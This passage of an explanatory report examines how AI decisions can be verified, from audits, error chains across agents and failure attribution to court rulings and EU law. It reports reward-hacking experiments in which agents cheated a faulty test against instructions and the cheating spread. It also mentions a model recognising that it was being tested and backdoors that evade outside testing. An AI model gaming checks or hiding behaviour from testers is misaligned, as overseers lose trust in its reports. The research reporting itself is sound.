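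Medicine has the same gap. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft reports that the AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials, and on 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47% for physicians. Every simulated case had a known diagnosis, and no patients were put at risk. But the simulation could not show whether real patients would describe their symptoms as clearly, whether doctors would follow the AI's advice, or whether anyone would live longer as a result.

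The randomised trial of AI in breast-cancer screening came closer to answering such questions, because it measured how many cancers staff found in real patients when clinics used the system. Its results apply to a narrower task than Microsoft's.

Randomisation can also get around part of the selective-labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release arrested people without payment or require cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

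The researchers still didn't know how people given cash bail would have behaved without it, but they could estimate how the recommendation changed who was given bail. Randomisation made the two groups similar, so each should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released without payment. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the recommendation, the judge demands bail in 250 cases, and 80 of the people released without bail offend. With the recommendation, the judge demands bail in 300 cases, and 60 of the people released without bail offend. The judge must then have demanded bail from about 20 more would-be offenders, however many there were altogether, and from about 30 more people who would not have offended.

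In the real trial, the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Those decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 76% when the judge had. Where they differed, the formula was usually harsher. The trial could provide only a range for how the formula would have done on its own, but the range was narrow enough to show that the formula would have made more mistakes than the judge about who would miss court or commit a violent crime.

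The Wisconsin trial and the New York study tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on hundreds of thousands of local cases and simulated its effect on past decisions. The Wisconsin court used a simple formula, and the trial covered about 1,900 cases in one county. An agency couldn't conclude from either study that its own risk score helps its officials. Dyevre finds that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

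### What queries can miss

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can still make up new cases instead of relying on the owner's records, and can use the same tests whatever kind of model is inside. If the auditor sends the scoring system two files that differ only in postcode and repeatedly gets different scores, this shows that postcodes affect the score.

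If the scores match, the auditor has learned much less. Suppose a file contains 20 yes-or-no facts, so that just over a million different files are possible. An auditor who tried 3,000 of them would have seen about 0.3%, and could easily miss a rule that applied only to people with a particular postcode, a gap in their records and a recent change of address. The rule of three doesn't help, because it only puts an upper limit on how often a fault occurs in typical cases, and a rule aimed at a handful of people could fall well within that limit. An auditor who could read the code or inspect the training data might find such a rule quickly, or at least learn which combinations to try.

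Queries also can't show why two systems with the same outputs produce them. One might have learned to read medical evidence, and the other to recognise the consultants who usually support strong claims. They could agree on every test file and then disagree on a claim supported by a new consultant. The auditor also can't tell from the answers alone whether the test cases were in the training data, or whether the model has recognised that it is being tested, as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

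This is why Casper and colleagues consider query access insufficient for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls it the minimum an audit needs and leaves open when auditors need more, so the two papers disagree less than they might seem to. Queries, with reliable correct answers to compare against, may be enough for an agency to learn how often its supplier's system misreads ordinary letters. They provide much weaker evidence against deliberate concealment, because computer scientists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of outside testing would reveal.

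## What changes when one AI decision feeds the next?

An agency could test each of its four systems from outside and still not know how often the whole chain reaches the right decision. A mistake by one system becomes part of the next one's input, and the systems may come from companies that never see one another's records.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose each of the four systems does its own job correctly 98% of the time when its input is correct. If errors are independent and nobody ever corrects one, the chance that a claim passes through without any error is

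0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92

Of 10,000 claims, nearly 800 would contain at least one error, compared with 200 for a single system. These figures are illustrative. With twenty such steps, 67% of claims would be free of errors, and with a hundred, 13% would be.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that multiplying the steps' probabilities gives a chain's exact chance of success if each probability is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps succeeded. People usually multiply each system's average accuracy instead, which gives the right answer only in special cases, such as when the errors are independent. If a bad scan confuses every system, the errors fall on the same few claims, and more of the other claims are free of errors. With four systems that are each wrong on 2% of claims, between 92% and 98% of claims would be free of errors,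 depending on how much the errors overlap. If the errors were independent, the result would be almost at the bottom of that range. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the product of average accuracies as a lower limit on success for chains in which errors tend to occur together.

A chain can still do worse than 92% if the systems perform worse inside it than they did in their separate tests. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which studies AI systems that work out value-added tax, attributes some of these losses to failures in the hand-over between systems. For example, the extraction system might record a walking distance of "20" without a unit, and the scoring system might read it as minutes, even if both systems had passed their own tests.

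The 92% counts claims without errors, but a claim with an error can still be decided correctly. For example, a misread walking distance makes no difference if the claimant hasn't lived in the country long enough to qualify. It is also hard to show that accumulated errors caused a particular failure. In *Less Is More* (2026), an AI agent that averaged 4.8 steps answered 25.0% of questions about computer programs correctly, while another method using the same model answered 58.3% correctly. The paper notes that 90% accuracy per step would leave only about 60% of answers correct, but acknowledges that the experiment did not isolate this effect. The agent also sometimes misinterpreted correct results from its tools.

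Chains do much better if something catches errors before the next step uses them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes AI agents that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves. An agent that was right 99.99% of the time would almost certainly have made a mistake within the first 100,000 moves. The researchers had several agents vote on each move, and the system finished without an error. Voting works if the agents rarely make the same mistake. If a smudge makes the consultant's "20" look like "200", three copies of the extraction system may all vote for 200.

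### Errors that change form

An error also becomes harder to recognise as it moves along a chain. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four AI agents that extracted figures from company filings, calculated changes and ratios, wrote a report and reviewed it. They planted 346 false figures in the first agent's output. In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second agent uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the third writes about "significant cost headwinds", and the fourth, which cannot see the filings, approves the report.

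A separate auditor model spotted 72.0% of the false figures in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report. Newer models would probably spot more, but some of the drop doesn't depend on the auditor's skill. In the benefit chain, anyone can check "200 metres" against the consultant's letter. But after the scoring system converts that figure into a score of 70 and the drafting system writes that "the evidence indicates reasonable mobility", a reviewer who has only the draft cannot recover the original figure.

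A chain of AI systems may fail to act on evidence of its own mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems made up of several AI agents. The first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model, Claude, read and classified the runs, so these percentages depend on its judgement.

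They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. It changed its own account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake.

### What a reviewing model adds

The fourth system in the benefit chain is meant to catch such mistakes. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong and it misses 10% of the errors. If somebody corrects every error it catches, 0.5% of letters will still be wrong. If shared blind spots raise its miss rate to 40%, 2% of letters will be wrong, which means 200 wrong letters per 10,000 claims instead of 50.

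Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. If one system errs on a proportion p₁ of cases and another on p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the proportion on which both err is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the drafting system is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer in 10%, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases when their errors are unrelated. A correlation of only about 0.23 raises this to 2%, and it reaches its maximum of 5% when the reviewer repeats every mistake in the drafts. The reviewer's overall error rate is 10% in each case, so the agency could not tell from its overall accuracy how many of the drafting system's errors it misses. The agency would have to test the reviewer on drafts that contain that system's real mistakes.

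### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using a reviewer from another company may help less than people expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

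The 60% figure matters most to an agency that runs two models and investigates only when they disagree. When both models were wrong on questions like these, they would agree about 60% of the time, and nobody would investigate. The figure is not the rate at which a reviewer would miss errors, because it leaves out questions that only one model got wrong.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim's team also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

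Studies from late 2026 found similar problems. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, and read the models' verdicts from both their internal activity and their written answers. With one method of reading internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely fell, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The models' accuracy mattered as much as the correlation, so an agency that picked a less accurate reviewer for variety could end up with more errors.

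Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared general language models with Jev, a cheaper kind of model that chooses among fixed answers and writes no text. When the language models judged the cases on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of their verdicts repeated Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers had predicted that the two designs would fail on different cases. Human ratings served as the correct answers, so some of the shared errors may reflect different ideas about how to apply the rating scale.

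A second model can still be useful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from that model's skill rather than from combining different models. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

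An agency therefore can't assume that a reviewer is independent just because it has a different brand name. The agency might prevent more shared mistakes by giving the reviewer evidence that the drafting system didn't have, or by having it start from the consultant's letter instead of the extracted facts. A human who opens the letter to check the walking distance is probably more independent than another language model reading the same smudged scan.

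Gorbett's team also proposes a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The agency could ask both models whether the claimant can walk more than 50 metres and, separately, whether 50 metres is the most she can walk. Only one can be true, so if both models answer yes to both questions, they must have made a shared mistake. The check misses cases in which both models consistently choose the wrong answer, so it gives only a minimum count of shared mistakes.

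### Finding the faulty step

When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the agency has to find out which system caused it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They collected 184 failures in the Who&When dataset. Three experts spent 84 hours identifying the decisive errors and were initially unsure about 15–30% of their answers. The best automated results were 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2% in finding the exact step.

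Later methods try to follow information through the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces information backwards from the failure and asks a model whether repairing each suspicious step would have prevented the failure. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks selected hand-overs to see whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with complete records of what each agent received.

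| Failed runs | Study | Right agent named | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% |
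| TraceElephant, full records | Chen and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and reruns | Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, three systems with planted errors | Guo and colleagues | 59.2–84.0% | 56.6–80.9% |

The TraceElephant results come from tests in which the method also received the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the method found the exact step only 27.6% of the time, even with reruns.

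The results have improved a great deal since 2025, through better methods and better models. GPT-4o, an older model, found 15.9% of the decisive steps in the automatically built systems when it just read the whole record, but 50.0% with Liao's method. Jev, the model Guo's team used, found 50.0% by reading the whole record, and their method added only four percentage points.

The highest scores come from planted errors, which can be easier to find than natural ones. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's 12,326 failures were made by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested a simple word-based classifier on two systems from that benchmark that are not in the table. The classifier used each step's reasoning without access to the other steps, and it picked out 95–100% of the planted errors.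 Because it couldn't compare a claim with earlier evidence, it must have relied on wording. Guo's team removed fields that gave away the planted step, but subtler clues may remain. In some other benchmarks, guessing does well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always blaming the last step was right for 88% of one model's failures on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks.

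Researchers also disagree about what counts as the faulty step. Suppose the extraction system misreads the letter and the reviewing system, whose job includes checking facts against documents, approves the draft. Under the 2025 definition, the extraction system made the decisive error. Under Chen's benchmark, the reviewing system did, because the chain could still have recovered until that system missed the misreading. The claimant could reasonably blame both suppliers.

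The fault may also lie outside the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the records of the 58 hand-built Who&When runs and found that 26 had ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### Cheating that spreads

The errors described so far were accidental, but AI systems that see one another's work can also pick up forbidden shortcuts. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. "Reward hacking" means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

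In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat labelled "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) still cheated. The record had still shown them code that passed the test.

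Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. After one planted cheat, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%. But in a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record.

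The results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating also did not always carry over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure fell to 39%, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in deployed systems.

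Something similar could happen in the benefit chain if the drafting system reads earlier letters as examples. Suppose the reviewer requires a page reference for every fact, and one letter passes with an invented reference. Later drafts might then contain invented references too, and the agency would have hundreds of related errors instead of one. Testing the drafting system separately wouldn't reveal this if it invented references only after seeing the approved letter.

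### Who holds the records?

Finding any of these faults requires records, which are often spread among several companies. The benefit chain's might look like this:

| Organisation | Records it probably has | What it may not be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency | The claimant's documents, her letter, the official's approval | Model versions and hidden instructions |
| Extraction supplier | The extracted facts and any warnings about bad scans | How the scoring system used the facts |
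| Scoring supplier | The facts it received, the score, the cut-off for high risk | The consultant's letter |
| Drafting and reviewing supplier | The prompt, the draft, the reviewer's comments | Why the score was high |
| Company hosting the language model | Which version of the model ran | What the agency did with its output |

According to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Businesses commonly log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but often not the model version, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped the result. If the supplier later replaces the model, nobody may be able to establish which configuration refused the claimant.

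When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and background information about the system from the records, the share of faulty steps found fell from 30% to 17%. They also judged that the agents' outputs alone were not enough to assign blame reliably in at least 21% of the Who&When failures. An agency that kept only the extracted facts, the score and the letter would have much the same problem.

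Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, propose auditing the whole cascade. They argue that auditors currently tend to examine a model by itself or test a finished application from outside. Examining a model by itself misses what happens when components interact, and testing from outside may show that something went wrong without showing why. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines, another company's service classifies the situation as a crisis, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report, even though each component might have worked as its maker intended.

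Under one proposed research agenda, auditors would trace data across company boundaries and measure how changes in one component affect the others. Its proponents have not yet tested such an audit, and they acknowledge that disclosing more about a system could help attackers. Publishing one model's weights would not be enough, because the software around it could still be secret.

### Joining the checks

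Even if each supplier could provide good evidence about its own system, the claimant would still need to know whether the combined evidence showed anything about her refusal. The answer differs for each of the four claims.

Proofs of execution can be combined if the suppliers link their commitments. For example, the agency could give the claimant a fingerprint of her documents when she applies. The extraction supplier would prove that its model turned documents with that fingerprint into facts with a second fingerprint, and the scoring supplier would prove that its model turned facts with the second fingerprint into a score with a third. Anyone could then check that the fingerprints match at each hand-over. Without these links, every proof could be valid even if somebody had changed the facts between extraction and scoring.

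The suppliers could also combine the proofs into one, called a recursive proof. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the scoring supplier can prove that it checked the extraction supplier's proof and found it valid. The drafting supplier can then do the same with the scoring supplier's proof, so the claimant would receive one short proof that covered the whole chain. Combining the proofs adds work to a process that is already slow for large models.

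Joining the proofs into a chain hardly weakens the guarantee. If each of four checks has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of accepting a false proof, the chance that any of them does is at most four in a billion, even if the failures are related. But the chain has to cover every step between the models. If an ordinary program converts the facts to another format, or an official edits the score, the fingerprints on either side won't match, and somebody has to prove or sign that change to connect them.

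**Repeatability.** If every system always gives the same output for the same input, so does the whole chain. If one supplier has deleted its old model, the whole chain can't be rerun, although the other suppliers can rerun their own parts from saved inputs. If a system's output varies slightly between runs, the effect on the final decision depends on the steps that follow. A change in the score from 69 to 71 might have no effect, but it might turn an approval into a refusal if the cut-off is 70.

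A chain of AI systems can have a low success rate even when each system has a high one. It is better to attach a precise claim to each hand-over, such as "page 1 of the consultant's letter gives a walking distance of 200 metres", and to test it before the next system uses it. If the claim is true, and the next system is right whenever its input is true, its output is also right. The same reasoning can be applied to each later system in the chain.

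Singh and Pawar tested checks of this kind with a program that matched numbers. With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures survived to the final report. A single check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, but checks at every hand-over reduced it to 16.2%. Most of that reduction came from the first check, which caught 75.4% of the false figures. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the final check, because no later agent could correct the errors it flagged. Early checks also lowered the reports' quality score from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. In about a third of the cases these checks caught, the next agent dropped the false figure but did not put in the right one.

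The data must also mean the same thing on both sides of a hand-over. The extraction system might correctly record that the claimant can walk 60 metres, while the eligibility rule depends on how far she can walk without severe pain. Both systems could pass their tests and still produce a wrong refusal. Nobody can write a testable hand-over claim for the risk score until people agree on what makes a score correct, so reasoning about the chain can't continue past that point.

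End-to-end tests can expose mismatches between systems that testing each one separately would miss. The agency could send invented claimants through the whole chain and save every intermediate result and the final decision, so that a correct decision wouldn't hide an earlier error. However, 300 tests without an error would show only that the error rate is probably no higher than 1%, and only for the combination of versions tested. If four suppliers each updated their systems once a month at different times, the agency would have 48 new combinations to test every year.

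A chain of AI systems can make decisions on bad grounds even if no single system does. Suppose the clinics in one district have old scanners, and the extraction system misreads their letters more often. The scoring system never receives a postcode, but people from that district still get worse scores. An audit of either system alone might find nothing improper.

Linked proofs can show that the file given to the scoring system contained no postcode, which is useful evidence about the grounds for its decision. They can't rule out that the system inferred where the claimant lived from the name of her clinic. A proof covering the whole chain would show only that the drafting system produced the reasons in her letter, not that those reasons are accurate. They are still that system's guess unless the scoring supplier passed on better evidence.

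## What do courts and laws require to be checkable?

The claimant can make few of these checks unless someone is required to give her the records. In three well-known cases, people's jobs or freedom depended on software they could not inspect. None involved a modern language model, but in each one a legal system had to decide how much evidence such people should get.

### Teachers who could not recalculate their scores

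Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District in Texas rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with secret software called EVAAS, which compared each teacher's students with the state average. Each teacher's category depended on the raw score divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and teachers with a result below −2 went into the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

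The teachers' union sued the Houston school district in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas examined what a teacher with a low score could check (*Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District*, 2017). She received a general description of the method and a list of her students, but not the equations, the source code or all the test results used in the comparison. The district didn't have the code either, and had never audited the scores or paid anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

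Even a teacher who found a mistake could not get it corrected promptly. The district said that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might alter all the other teachers' results. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind everyone else's scores to verify her own. Small errors could also be serious, since a score of −2.01 put a teacher in a different category from −1.99.

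The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory reported cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. An appeals court ruled that they had been entitled to run their own tests, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The Houston judge held that the teachers needed a similar opportunity. He did not think this required SAS to reveal its trade secrets, but a public body that can't give people a fair hearing while using a secret algorithm has to stop using the algorithm for that purpose.

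A footnote in the ruling separates two questions. The first is whether the software calculated a score correctly from the right data, which is close to the execution claim. The second is whether the score measured good teaching, which belongs to the correctness claim. On the first question, the judge refused to dismiss the teachers' complaint that they couldn't verify the calculation. They lost on the second, even though he assumed their criticisms were right, because the Constitution required only that a rational official could think the scores would help. He accepted that governments may use "blunt tools".

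The case settled without a final judgment. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, a national teachers' union.

### A prison sentence and a secret risk score

Eric Loomis had less success in Wisconsin. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also said he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the risk-assessment system, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness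 of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check whether his COMPAS scores were accurate because the developer treated the formula as a trade secret. An expert witness testified that the judge didn't even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

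The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), by a vote of 7–0 according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The court reasoned that Loomis could check the information behind the scores, such as his criminal record and his questionnaire answers, even though he couldn't see how COMPAS weighted it. It also noted that the trial judge had given other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without the scores. No one can test that claim, because the judge can't decide the case again as if he had never seen the scores.

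The justices did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. The scores cannot determine whether a person goes to prison, how severe the sentence is, or whether the person can safely remain in the community. Sentencing reports that include them must also warn judges that:

- the formula is secret;
- the scores describe groups and can't identify which individuals will reoffend;
- nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
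- some studies suggested that it might rate members of minorities as higher risks than it should;
- its developer designed it to help prison authorities make decisions after sentencing.

These warnings give reasons the score might be wrong but not how large the error might be, so a judge can't easily know how far to discount it. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted by ProPublica, doubted that judges could follow the instructions in practice, since a high score would still make a lenient sentence less likely.

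The Houston ruling cited *Loomis* as a case in which the score had not been decisive. This distinction gives public bodies a reason to describe any score as just one factor. Houston's school district described its score that way, but the judge did not believe that a hearing officer would feel free to ignore it when official policy was to remove teachers with low scores.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

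Horizon was ordinary accounting software that the British Post Office introduced in 1999. The sub-postmasters who ran local branches used it to record sales and cash. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters repay the money, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Faults in the software had created false shortfalls. Over 900 people were wrongly caught up in prosecutions, according to Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*.

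One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000 that Horizon showed as missing, and she went to prison while pregnant. Sub-postmasters like her could count the cash and compare it with the figures on the screen, but that couldn't show whether a person or a program had caused a gap. The records that might have shown the cause belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that supplied Horizon. They included lists of known faults and evidence that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for more data. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

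English law made the sub-postmasters' position worse. From 1984, a party who relied on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, had argued that it was burdensome and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from bad data. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise, as SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) explains.

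A defendant can in principle rebut the presumption. But Misra needed the Post Office's records to find evidence of a fault, and without such evidence she had a harder time persuading a court to let her see more of them. Removing the presumption would have put the burden back on the prosecution, but would not by itself have stopped a prosecutor from withholding what it knew.

All of this happened without AI. Horizon's engineers could read its code line by line, but that did not help a sub-postmaster who had no access to it.

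The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in January 2025 (*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Academics from the research project PROBabLE Futures (2025) replied that both the old requirement and the presumption were outdated, because police and courts now use AI systems whose outputs are probabilities, for example to identify suspects from their faces or to predict risk. Asking whether the computer was "working" is a poor test for such systems, since a face-matching program can run as designed and still pick out the wrong person.

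The call closed in April 2025. Its official page still listed it only as closed after Keir Starmer's government ended in 2026. The presumption appears to remain in place.

### American tests for expert evidence

US federal courts start from the opposite position when a party offers expert evidence. The party has to persuade the judge that the evidence is reliable before the jury hears it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested questions for judges to ask about an expert's method:

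- Can people test it, and have they done so?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Are there standards for how to use it?
- Has it been through peer review and publication?
- Do other experts in the field generally accept it?

Judges may give these questions different weights or add others. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now allows expert testimony only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

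The *Daubert* questions can be applied to black-box AI because none of them concerns how the method works inside. They cover testing and error rates, which are the evidence that reliabilists rely on. But Judge Richard Sullivan said that a system nobody can explain might be reliable and still not suit the traditional *Daubert* analysis, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*.

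The gap is bigger when no expert testifies. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The officer can't say how often ChatGPT gets such identifications wrong, and the defence can't cross-examine ChatGPT.

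Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap by applying the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The latest draft, described in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice before using the evidence.

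The note that accompanies the draft lists questions that would help with several of the claims in this chain. Judges would consider whether:

- the training data represented the people involved in the case;
- anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances;
- its records would allow someone to reproduce or audit the output;
- independent evaluators and the opposing party had access to it.

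According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party could overcome this with an expert who describes the training and presents studies showing a low error rate. The draft therefore adopts the reliabilist argument but requires the party that wants to use the system to supply the evidence.

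Some public commenters thought the rule was premature because courts had no real problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already reaching criminal courts without experts. Others wanted to require an expert in every case. In May 2026, the committee decided not to send the redraft out for comment until it had consulted technical experts.

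Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version of the rule was then more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed at all. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

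Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, and he would extend this to an AI system's output. The existing exceptions would then let in some AI evidence. Furman's committee considered hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the original speaker in court, which is impossible with an AI system. Judges already know the hearsay rules well, which is an advantage of Bellin's approach. But those rules developed around human memory and honesty, and they may not lead a judge to ask for an error rate.

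### European rules on automated decisions

American evidence rules matter only once somebody is in court. The European Union also gives people rights against the organisation that made the decision.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally protects people from decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

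In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when choosing whether to offer a contract. If only the last step in the chain counted as a decision, the agency could argue that it had only produced a score, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the score had been calculated.

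In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

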